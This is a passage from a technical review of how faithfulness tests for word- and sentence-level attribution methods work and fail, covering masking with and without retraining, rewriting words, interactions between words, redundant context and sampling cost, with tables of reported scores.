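| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients |
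|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method is best for every model and dataset. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients is worse than random for the LSTM but the best method for RoBERTa. For RoBERTa, it is also best on both sets of film reviews but worst on all three bAbI tasks, although it needs about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient. Some scores are very uncertain, such as the one for RoBERTa's gradient on Anemia, where the interval runs from about 4 to 30. The hospital records also average more than 2,200 tokens, and RoBERTa processed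 at most 512 of them, so the two models did not use the same text.

Masking can also reveal the label. If an explanation picks out "bad" in negative reviews, the tester masks it there, so the remaining uses of "bad" are mostly in positive reviews, in phrases like "not bad". A retrained model can then learn that "bad" signals a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can only make an explanation look less faithful than it is, because it raises the retrained model's performance. On bAbI-3, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly when the share of masked tokens reached 60%.

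Even a perfectly measured score would not show whether a particular explanation is right, because it averages performance over a whole test set, where one badly wrong explanation among a thousand barely affects it. Testing each method also requires training 45 models per dataset (nine levels of masking, five random seeds), and after the first step the rankings come from these new models. Someone reading a highlighted review sees only the first ranking, from the original model. Madsen and colleagues therefore say that the test measures faithfulness for a model architecture, not for a specific trained model.

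### Models that accept masked text

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) train the model on masked text in advance, so it needs no retraining during the test. They leave half of each training batch complete and mask a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in each text in the other half. The counterfactual training of Hase and colleagues is similar but uses a few fixed amounts of text.

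The test follows the steps of Recursive ROAR but uses the same model throughout. A tester can therefore apply it to the model people use, and even to a single text.

Across 16 datasets, this training did not reduce performance on complete texts, though it took up to about twice as many passes through the data. With every token masked, ordinary models did worse than always guessing the most common class, but the specially trained ones did not.

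Madsen and colleagues also used a statistical test to check whether the masked texts were out-of-distribution. They compared the model's internal activity on texts masked according to each explanation with its activity on randomly masked texts held back from training. Only the specially trained models passed consistently. Passing doesn't prove that the masked texts are in-distribution, since the test can miss a real difference.

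The table compares their scores for RoBERTa with those from Recursive ROAR, in percent. The first four methods ignore whether a token counts for or against the prediction.

| Explanation | SST, Recursive ROAR | SST, prepared model | bAbI-2, Recursive ROAR | bAbI-2, prepared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 26.1 | 40.4 | 57.8 | 96.3 |
| Gradient times input | 18.6 | 23.5 | 48.1 | 92.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 32.9 | 45.3 | 42.0 | 98.3 |
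| Masking one token at a time | – | 54.9 | – | 96.3 |
| The same, with signs | – | 171.3 | – | 136.0 |
| Search for the best masking order | – | 187.3 | – | 139.2 |

Scores can exceed 100% because, when an explanation distinguishes words that support the correct label from words that count against it, the test can remove only the supporting words. The remaining words then push the model towards the wrong answer, so it does worse than with every token masked.

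Madsen and colleagues suggest that their training makes explanations more faithful, but the higher scores are weak evidence for this. Under Recursive ROAR, each new model can adapt to the missing words, which probably keeps its performance high and so lowers the explanations' scores. The ranking of methods also changed on bAbI-2, where Integrated Gradients went from last of the three gradient methods to first by a small margin, so someone choosing a method would pick a different one depending on which repair they used.

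It is unsurprising that the last three methods in the table lead, since they work by masking tokens and the search directly optimises the score. This advantage is less of a problem on a model that has learned to handle masked tokens than it was for random search on ordinary models, because high scores no longer come from strange inputs.

The main limitation is that someone must train the model this way. The method also needs a mask token, which most text-generating models lack. Madsen and colleagues suggest that developers could add one in further training, or that a tester could tell an instruction-following model that parts of the text are redacted.

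### Deleting part of a word

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, change the input instead of the model. Ordinary comprehensiveness removes every top-ranked word completely, so it can't distinguish an explanation that gives two words 0.9 and 0.2 from one that gives them 0.5 each. Their soft version blanks out part of each token's embedding, in proportion to the token's score. If token $i$ has embedding $x_i$ and a score $a_i$ between 0 and 1, the model receives

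$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i$$

where $e_i$ is a random list of zeros and ones and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. For soft sufficiency, each entry of $e_i$ is 1 with probability $a_i$, so a token with a score of 0.9 keeps about 461 of 512 numbers. For soft comprehensiveness the probability is $1 - a_i$, and the same token keeps about 51. The tester doesn't need to choose how many top words to remove.

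The soft measures scored a real explanation above a random one for the same text more often than the ordinary measures did. The share rose from 39% to 53% for comprehensiveness and from 35% to 46% for sufficiency.

These are improvements, but picking at random would select the real explanation 50% of the time. Ties count as failures, which may account for some of the shortfall. Results also varied a lot between tasks. The real explanation scored better on soft comprehensiveness 65% of the time on AG News and 41% on a reading comprehension task.

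The comparison assumes that real explanations are nearly always more faithful than random ones. Chrysostomou and Aletras found cases in which random scores beat established methods. If those methods were unfaithful in those cases, an accurate measure should not rank them above random scores. Softer deletion also still gives the model inputs it never trained on, because a partly blanked embedding matches no word in the vocabulary.

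### The same ranking, three times as many words

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a bias in a variant of the soft test for models that generate text. This variant keeps each whole token with a probability equal to its score. If three words have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the test keeps 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8 words on average. Scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 rank the words in the same order, but the test then keeps only 0.6 words on average. The first explanation will usually do better on sufficiency just because the model sees more of the text.

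The effect was large. On long film reviews, with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on soft sufficiency, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 and got 0.089. Random scores beat every established method in the comparison and came second only to Grad-ELLM, a new method by Huang and Chan that combines gradients with attention and kept 62 words.

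Their correction raises all the scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ in an explanation to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the expected share of tokens kept equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

With a target of 0.4, both explanations of the three words keep 1.2 words on average:

| Original scores | Words kept | Power | Corrected scores | Words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
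| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.17 | 0.80, 0.33, 0.07 | 1.2 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.51, 0.41, 0.28 | 1.2 |

The tester repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve. For comprehensiveness, the corrected scores give the probability of removal instead.

The correction equalises the amount of text but not the scale of the explanations. Each score in the second original set is exactly a third of its counterpart in the first, yet after correction the first set favours the top word much more strongly. Dividing every score by a constant can therefore still change a method's result. Scaling all explanations to the same maximum before the correction would prevent this.

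Huang and Chan applied the corrected test to Llama and Mistral, another language model of similar size, on three classification tasks and two text-generation tasks. No method was clearly best on sufficiency. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness for both models, 0.919 for one and 0.520 for the other.

Grad-ELLM's average of 0.919 depends heavily on one dataset of yes/no questions, on which it scored 2.398. Without that dataset, its average would be 0.55, slightly behind three older methods. On the other model, it led the next best method by only 0.003. The number of layers Grad-ELLM uses was also chosen separately for each dataset and model, based on which number did best on these same measures. The other methods don't seem to have had this advantage.

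Random scores remained hard to beat. On average comprehensiveness, they beat three of the eight real methods for one model, and for the other they beat two and tied with a third. With a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, random scores again beat three methods, including Integrated Gradients. Most methods beat random scores only when the target share was above 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the explanations put the top words in the wrong order.

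### Replacing words with other words

A test can also avoid gaps by rewriting the text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, use a second language model, the editor, to replace the top-ranked words. They train it on texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked, each with its label and the original text, so that it learns to fill gaps with words that suit a given label.

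To test an explanation, they mask the 10% of tokens it ranks highest and use the editor to fill them in so that the text fits the model's second most likely label. If the prediction doesn't change, they try the top 20%, and so on up to 50%. The fewer tokens they have to replace to change the prediction, the more faithful they consider the explanation.

The experiments used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. One had further training on each classification task, and the other had only general training to follow instructions. An edited text counted as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. For the instruction-following version, 93% to 99% of texts with mask tokens were out-of-distribution, compared with 20% to 81% of texts with words erased and 1% to 11% of texts changed by editors.

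For the version trained on the task, almost no text counted as out-of-distribution, even when mask tokens covered half of it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that such models tolerate altered input better. They also note that task training can erase the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognise strange text. The low figures may therefore mean only that the detector had stopped working.

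On short film reviews, with the smallest editor and the task-trained model, gradient norms needed 33% to 34% of the tokens on average, compared with 45% for random scores and 46% for Integrated Gradients. The differences were smaller for the instruction-following version, where gradient norms needed 41% and random scores 45%. On AG News, no method consistently beat random scores for that version.

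The choice of editor can change how explanation methods rank. For the instruction-following model on AG News, KernelSHAP did best with GPT-J (6 billion parameters) as the editor, but worse than random with Pythia, a smaller model. These differences are only one or two percentage points on 200 texts, so they could be noise. For short film reviews, the methods ranked similarly with all three editors. But the editors all had the same kind of training, so they may share biases.

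Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that an editor may exploit the model's shortcuts to change the prediction. A more basic problem is that the editor adds information as well as removing it. In the invented review "I thought the film was good", the word "thought" may contribute almost nothing to a positive prediction. If an explanation wrongly ranks it first, the editor can write "I doubted the film was good", and the prediction will probably change. The explanation then passes because its top word was a convenient place to insert a doubt, so the result is weak evidence about why the model classified the original as positive.

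### Building the test into the model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published by Guide Labs in August 2026, extends masked training from a final stage to the whole of a language model's training. Of its two conditions for faithfulness, agreement concerns how well the scores predict the effect of a change, and validity concerns whether training covered such changes. In symbols, agreement requires

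$$|\Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell}| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta \ell$ is the change in the model's output when someone makes the edit, $\widehat{\Delta \ell}$ is the change that the explanation's scores predict without running the model on it, and $\xi$ is the tolerance.

Validity can hold even when agreement fails. In the "not bad" example, the separate effects of removing each word add up to 0.9, but removing both lowers the output by only 0.2. If the model had trained on texts with such gaps, scores equal to the separate effects would satisfy both conditions for single words, but only validity for the pair.

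Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, learns by filling in masked tokens. The share of masked tokens varies randomly between blocks of text, so the model sees blocks ranging from nearly complete to almost fully masked. A mask therefore comes to mean "no information at this position", and Guide Labs uses it as the baseline for Integrated Gradients.

They say that the model trained on every state along the path from this baseline to the real text. That is true of the two ends, but masked training doesn't include the mixed embeddings between them. Replacing whole tokens with masks fits the validity condition better.

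Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because the models also differ in training data and design, and Steerling-8B has an extra component that expresses its predictions in terms of human-readable concepts.

The strongest objection is that any retrained copy may not work like the model already in use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* itself points out that two equally accurate models can produce contradictory attributions for the same input. The objection no longer applies if a lender also makes its decisions with the mask-trained model, but then the lender has to choose its model partly for how well people can test it.

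## How do context and distance between words affect the tests?

Deletion tests would give confusing results even if a model handled gaps in a text perfectly and the choice of replacement rule no longer mattered. This is because the effect of removing a word depends on which other words are present. Those words may be far away in the text, and the number of combinations a tester could try grows very quickly with the text's length.

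### Why one score per word can mislead

In the invented review "The acting was not bad", the Shapley values are 0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad". Removing "bad" lowers the model's output from 0.7 to 0.4, although a tester who sees the −0.05 would expect a slight rise.

The −0.05 is an average of two opposite effects and matches neither. The table shows what someone would predict from the scores. With Shapley values, they start from 0.5 and add the score of each word present. With single-deletion scores (0.6 for "not" and 0.3 for "bad"), they start from 0.7 and subtract the score of each word removed.

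| Words present | Model's output | Predicted from Shapley values | Predicted from single deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.2 |

The Shapley values give the right output for the full text and for the text with both words removed, but they are off by 0.35 when only one word is removed. The single-deletion scores are right for the full text and when one word is removed, but they give a negative probability when both are removed. A test that removes one word at a time would therefore favour single-deletion scores, while a test that removes both words would favour Shapley values.

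What both explanations lack is a number for the pair. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects leave out:

$$0.7 - 0.4 - 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.7$$

Starting from 0.5, "not" alone lowers the output by 0.1, "bad" alone lowers it by 0.4, and having both words adds 0.7 on top of those two effects. These numbers reproduce all four outputs, and the largest is the effect of combining the two words.

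### When either word is enough

Single-word deletion can also miss the effect of redundant words. Suppose a model outputs 0.9 for a review that contains "superb", "wonderful" or both, and 0.5 for the same review with neither. If the review contains both, deleting either one leaves the output at 0.9 because the other is still there. Single-word deletion therefore gives each word a score of zero, the same as "the", although deleting both lowers the output by 0.4. Shapley values split that 0.4 equally, giving each word 0.2.

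An explanation that ranks "superb" first, "the" second and "wonderful" third would be right about "superb", but its comprehensiveness would stay at zero until all three words were removed.

Some redundancy comes only from the scale of the output, because probabilities can't exceed 1. Suppose each word multiplies the odds of a positive verdict by nine. Starting from even odds, one word gives 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9, and two words give 81 to 1, or 0.988. Either word alone adds 0.4 to the probability, but removing one of the two lowers it by only 0.088. On the logit scale, which is the logarithm of the odds, the two effects add up. Changing the scale this way doesn't help with "not bad", because "bad" lowers the output in one context and raises it in another.

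Long prompts for language models often repeat facts and instructions. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose scoring each part of a prompt by how much information it adds about the output once the rest is known. They imagine a traveller who hears "turn left" from one person, hears it again from another, and turns left. They want an explanation to give most of the credit to the first person and almost none to the second. But they prove that exact duplicates both score zero under their measure, so the first person would get no credit either. This contradicts their claim that adding redundant text leaves existing scores unchanged.

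A fact stated twice in the context can look like something the model already knew. One procedure in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) removes each passage in turn and attributes the answer to the model's own knowledge if no removal lowers the answer's probability. If two passages state the same fact, removing either one leaves the other, so the probability might not drop even when the model relied on the context.

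Redundancy also affects which questions end up in a benchmark. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a procedure that masks each element of a page in turn, labels the element whose removal changes the answer most as the source, and discards ambiguous cases. The procedure kept 68% of questions whose answer appeared once on the page, but only 37% of those whose answer appeared again elsewhere. The share of questions with repeated answers fell from 21% to 12%, which made the remaining set easier for any method that works by deletion.

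### How can a test credit combinations?

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) discusses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give one score per word assign positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which suggests that "fails" is a word of praise, but masking only "never" turns the model's prediction negative. The paper's method also scores combinations of words, including the double negative.

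To compare such explanations with ordinary ones, they test how well each explanation predicts the model's output when random sets of words are masked. If $f(S)$ is the output with only the words in $S$ present, $\hat f(S)$ is the explanation's prediction and $\bar f$ is the average output, the score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \big(\hat f(S) - f(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S \big(f(S) - \bar f\big)^2}$$

A perfect explanation scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. For "not bad", the predictions from the Shapley values in the table score −0.31. The best pair of word scores, with a free choice of starting point, reaches 0.35. Adding the interaction between the two words raises the score to 1, so an explanation does score higher on this test for finding the interaction.

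Kang and colleagues used 10,000 random masks for each real text. Their method predicted the outputs up to 20% better than explanations with one score per word. It handled about 1,000 features, compared with about 20 for earlier methods of finding interactions, but it still needed around 20,000 model runs for a text with 100 features.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of model runs needed about tenfold. It uses decision trees to find the important combinations of words, relying on the observation that when a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. With more runs, its explanations kept getting more accurate, while explanations with one score per word stopped improving. More runs reduce sampling error, but a list of single-word scores still can't represent interactions between words.

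Random masking removes about half the words on average. For an ordinary classifier, the $R^2$ score therefore partly measures how the model treats badly damaged text, and some of the interactions may occur only in such text. A model trained on masked text, like those of Madsen and colleagues, would make this test easier to interpret.

Kang and colleagues also adapt the deletion test. They use the explanation to choose the set of $r$ words whose joint removal should change the output most, instead of removing the words with the highest individual scores. In the "superb" and "wonderful" review with $r = 2$, they would choose both words if the explanation included the interaction, whereas single-deletion scores would give them no reason to choose either.

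### Tokens, pairs and spans at equal length

Explanations that name single tokens, pairs of tokens or pairs of spans (runs of neighbouring tokens) are difficult to compare, because removing the top span pair deletes more text than removing the top token. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, therefore equalise the number of tokens. They count the distinct tokens in the top span pairs, then take enough single tokens or token pairs to match that number.

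They used two tasks in which the model compares two pieces of text: SNLI, and FEVER, where it checks a claim against evidence. Each pair links one piece of text to the other. In an example from Sun, the name "Rodney" appears in both a claim and its evidence, and the match between the two supports the claim. Single-token scores can highlight both names but cannot show that they match.

The 12 comparisons covered two models (BERT and BART) and three ways of computing scores (Shapley values, attention and Integrated Gradients). Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in 7 comparisons and token pairs in 5. Span pairs never came first, probably because a span contains words that contribute little to the prediction. On sufficiency, span pairs did best in 7 comparisons and single tokens in 3. The sufficiency result is hard to interpret because the paper's formula treats higher scores as better,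 while the captions of its detailed charts treat lower scores as better.

Sun and colleagues also tested simulatability, using a second model in place of a person. Span pairs helped the second model most in 9 of the 12 comparisons, raising its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances two kinds of error, by up to 7.9 points. The second model saw explanations of the test inputs, unlike the participants in Hase and Bansal's study. The highlights may therefore have contained hints about the prediction, so the gain doesn't necessarily mean that the second model learned how the original one works.

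Span pairs and token pairs also agreed more with human annotations than single tokens did, but part of this advantage comes from the format. For BERT on FEVER, randomly chosen span pairs had an average precision of 67.5%, compared with 61.1% for the best single-token explanation.

Equalising the number of tokens improves this deletion test, but the test still doesn't measure interactions, because it splits every pair into its tokens before removing them. An explanation that names the pair "not" and "bad" would get the same comprehensiveness score as one that ranks the two words separately at the top, because the test removes the same words for both. To give credit for the pair, a tester would have to run the model on the text with both words, with only "not", with only "bad", and with neither, then check whether the claimed interaction matches the measured one.

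### When grammar picks out a distant word

In English, a verb agrees with its subject even when other nouns stand between them. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) uses this rule to test explanations. A model reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "the link provided by the editor above", and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. The verb must agree with "link", not "editor". If the model predicts correctly, the explanation passes when it gives its highest score to the subject.

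The test leaves the text unchanged, so it avoids the problem of unnatural input. It also needs no human annotators, since grammar software can find the subjects. Poerner and colleagues ran it on about 1.4 million correct predictions from Wikipedia sentences.

A different test, for tasks where short, local clues are enough, uses hybrid documents. It shuffles the sentences of many test documents, joins them in groups of ten and has a model classify each group. Each sentence stays intact, although the hybrid document as a whole makes no sense. If the model predicts "electronics", the explanation passes when its top word comes from a document about electronics.

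The table gives the share of tests passed for an LSTM.

| Explanation | Hybrid reviews | Hybrid newsgroup posts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Deleting one word | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Replacing one word with zeros | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
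| LIME on short extracts | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Last word before the verb | – | – | 0.66 |

LIME on short extracts, Poerner and colleagues' version of LIME, runs the model on extracts of one to six words. It came first on newsgroup posts and close to first on reviews, but on subject-verb agreement it barely beat always choosing the last word. A six-word extract can't contain both a verb's position and a subject ten words earlier, so the method can't detect the link between them. A tester who used only hybrid documents would have recommended it for every task.

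The replacement rule mattered here too. Replacing a word with zeros passed the agreement test at a rate of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for deleting it. Poerner and colleagues suspect that deletion disturbs the sentence structure more.

The last row also shows a weakness of the agreement test. Always choosing the last word passes 66% of the time, so the subject stands directly before the verb in about two thirds of the sentences, and those sentences don't test distance. Even if DeepLIFT got all of these right, its score of 0.85 means it found the subject in about 56% of the rest. LIME on short extracts could have reached 0.67 while missing nearly every distant subject. Scoring sentences separately by the distance between subject and verb would show how well each method finds distant subjects.

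### Why the model may use another cue

Grammar determines which word should matter, but a model can get the right answer from a different word. In "few if any events in history", the subject is "events", but "few" also signals a plural. If the model relied on "few", a faithful explanation would rank "few" first and fail a test that expects "events". A model could also copy the number of the nearest noun, which works whenever that noun matches the subject in number.

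For this reason, *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) uses agreement to test plausibility, not faithfulness. Replacing "link" with "links" and "editor" with "editors", one at a time, would show which noun changes the model's prediction, and both edits leave a natural sentence. The noun an explanation picks could then be checked against that result as well as against a grammar rule.

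When a model predicted the wrong number, Poerner and colleagues accepted an explanation if it pointed to any noun with the predicted number. The best explanations passed only 63% of these tests. When a model predicts the wrong number, it may be relying on something other than a noun, so the low pass rate may be due as much to the models as to the explanations.

In a test on hybrid documents, an explanation can pass by pointing to an unexpected cue, as long as the cue is in the right passage. In the newsgroup data, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a model has probably learned to treat it as a sign of electronics. A human annotator did not mark the name as relevant, but an explanation that points to it would pass the hybrid test. However, an explanation that correctly attributes a negative verdict to a critical sentence in a favourable review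 would fail. Poerner and colleagues conclude that the absolute scores are unreliable but that comparisons between methods are still useful.

### What length does to the calculation

Exact Shapley values need the model's output for all $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features:

| Features | Example | Subsets | Time at 1,000 runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | COMPAS defendant | 128 | 0.1 seconds |
| 20 | German Credit applicant | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
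| 44 | average AG News text | 1.8 × 10¹³ | about 560 years |

Even a short news item has too many subsets of words to test them all, so software estimates the values from a sample of subsets. Krishna and colleagues used 2,000 samples for each COMPAS prediction, many times the number of possible subsets. For each AG News text, they used 500 samples, which covered at most about 3 in every 100 billion subsets.

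Sampling adds an error that has nothing to do with the model or the definition of the score. In the "not bad" example, a random order of joining gives "bad" a credit of either −0.4 or +0.3, with equal probability. The average is −0.05, but single results are 0.35 away from it, so the typical error after $N$ random orders is

$$\frac{0.35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

In a two-word example where four runs would give the exact answer, an estimate from 25 orders has the wrong sign about 21% of the time, and one from 100 orders about 7%. Getting the typical error down to 0.01 takes 1,225 orders. In a longer text, the credit for a word can depend on dozens of others.

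When a sampled explanation does badly on a faithfulness test, either the method or the small sample may be at fault. Repeating the calculation with different random subsets helps show which. If the scores change a lot between repetitions, sampling error is a likely cause, but if they hardly change and the explanation still fails, more runs won't help.

### Scoring sentences instead of words

One way to shorten the list of features is to score larger units. A language model often answers a question from a supplied document, called the context. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines context attribution as scoring each part of the context, usually a sentence, by how far it led the model to write a particular statement. The paper distinguishes this from finding text that supports the statement. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence caused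 the statement even though nothing in the document supports it.

Their method resembles LIME. It removes a random half or so of the sentences, measures the probability that the model would still write the same statement, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a linear surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the real one:

$$\operatorname{logit} f(v) \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

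Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't, $f(v)$ is the probability of the statement, and the weight $w_i$ is sentence $i$'s score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero.

An ordinary regression would need at least 99 runs for 98 sentences, but 32 were enough in one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that fewer runs can be enough because a model often relies on only a few sources for a given statement, which leaves a few large weights to find among many zeros.

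Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the scores in two ways. One is a deletion test that removes the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measures the fall in the log-probability of the statement. The other, the linear datamodelling score, tests whether the scores predict the effect of removing random sets of sentences. For each random selection $v_k$, the tester adds up the scores of the sentences that remain and compares these sums with the real probabilities:

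$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(v_k)\big\},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_i w_i v_{k,i}\big\}\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation. On both measures, their method matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. They tested it on news summaries and two sets of questions, with two language models. It had something of an advantage on the linear datamodelling score, because it learns its scores from random removals and the measure then tests them on more random removals.

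On the four versions of "not bad", the measure gives 0.4 to both the Shapley values and the single-deletion scores, although one explanation counts "bad" for the prediction and the other counts it against. No pair of scores can put all four outputs in the right order. "Not" and "bad" each lower the output when they appear alone, so both scores would have to be negative, but that would wrongly imply that the two words together lower it even more.

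Using sentences instead of words as the units removes many interactions of this kind, since "not" and "bad" are usually in the same sentence. But interactions can remain when a question needs one fact from each of two documents. Removing either fact can be enough to lose the answer, so the effects of removing each one add up to more than the effect of removing both. Butler and colleagues found that adding interactions improved on LASSO for a set of questions like this, even with sentences as the units.

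Redundant sentences remain a problem too. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion scores can identify where a model's claim came from, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 for six models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, with 64 random removals per claim, scored 0.51 on the one model tested, no better than chance. When other passages or the model's memory can supply the same fact, removing a passage hardly lowers the claim's probability, whether or not the model used that passage.

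### How many model runs are enough?

Leave-one-out removes one unit at a time, so it takes as many extra runs as there are units. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) timed it on documents averaging about 37 units. It took 33 to 36 times as long as their own method, which predicts the leave-one-out scores from attention weights in a single run. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method with 128 removals took 68 to 88 times as long.

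The single-run method was also better than leave-one-out at finding passages that people had marked as evidence. The two methods did about equally well when removing one unit could change the prediction, but leave-one-out did worse in other cases, including documents with duplicate evidence. This comparison measures whether the methods find passages relevant to the question, which isn't the same as finding passages the model used.

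*AttriBoT* (2024) takes another shortcut and calculates leave-one-out scores on a smaller model, but the smaller the stand-in, the less its scores match those of the real model. Shortcuts like these come with no guarantee. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved one in November 2026. Their algorithm estimates all $n$ leave-one-out scores to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, with high probability, using on the order of

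$$\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

model evaluations. The second term doesn't contain $n$. For a fixed accuracy, a prompt of a million tokens needs no more evaluations than one of a hundred thousand, once both are long enough for the second term to be the smaller one. Halving the error roughly doubles the number.

The algorithm gives each token a dial that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed). It calculates how the output changes when many dials are turned slightly in random combinations, rather than one by one. From these changes it works out what would happen if a single dial were turned all the way to 1. The calculation gives the gradient for every token at once, so the algorithm needs few evaluations.

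The proof assumes the model is stable, meaning that the higher-order terms in the output's response to the dials shrink quickly. Stability depends partly on how the tester builds the dials. Liaw and colleagues gradually mask the attention to each token and find that this seems to suit transformers. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm with the same kind of access can succeed with substantially fewer evaluations.

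The algorithm with this guarantee saves computation only on long inputs. With the settings in the proof and $\varepsilon = 1/16$, it evaluates about 360 units exactly, in addition to the random combinations, so for an input of 98 sentences, removing each one in turn would take fewer evaluations. Each of the algorithm's evaluations also takes more computation than an ordinary run and needs access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial service usually lack.

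Liaw and colleagues used a language model with 1 billion parameters and a prompt of 12 passages, one of which contained the answer. They calculated that passage's score exactly and estimated the scores of the other 11. The estimated higher-order terms shrank as stability requires over the four orders they checked. They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and point out that with 12 passages, removing each one in turn may be faster than their method.

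Calculating leave-one-out scores faster does not solve the problem of redundancy. In the review with "superb" and "wonderful", both words have scores of zero, so accurate estimates would also be close to zero.

### Interactions between columns

Tabular models also have interactions. Suppose a lender's score is income times age, both in standardised units, and an applicant has an income of 1.5 and an age of −0.5. The score is −0.75. Setting either column to its average makes the score zero, so single-column deletion attributes −0.75 to each column, and the two attributions add up to twice the actual score. Shapley values attribute half the score, −0.375, to each column.

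A tester can directly examine how two columns of a table interact. Seven columns form 21 pairs and twenty form 190, and the pairs are the same for every applicant. Testing every combination of 20 incomes and 20 ages takes 400 runs for one applicant, and repeating this for a few dozen applicants shows whether the pattern holds. But a text of 44 tokens has 946 pairs of positions, and the next text fills those positions with different words. A vocabulary of 37,000 tokens allows about 684 million pairs of tokens, most of which a tester will never see in the data.

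Distance has no counterpart in a table either, because the order of the columns carries no meaning. But the columns of a 128-column table still have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ subsets, far more than the words of a short news text have, so exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute there too unless the model's structure allows a shortcut.

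## Where can a known correct answer come from?

A ground-truth attribution is a set of scores known to be correct. With one, a tester could check an explanation directly instead of through a deletion test. Researchers can sometimes construct these scores for a tabular model. For a text model, they have to plant part of the answer in the training data or build the model by hand.

### Tables with known answers

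A linear model is the easiest case, because anyone can read its coefficients. For *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for explanations of tabular models, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) trained logistic regression models on seven real tables. They took the coefficients as the correct answer and measured how well six explanation methods recovered them. On a table of credit data with 23 columns, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients had a feature agreement of 1.00 with the coefficients, and LIME had 0.91. Gradient times input scored 0.21 and SHAP 0.20, only a little above the 0.15 for random scores.

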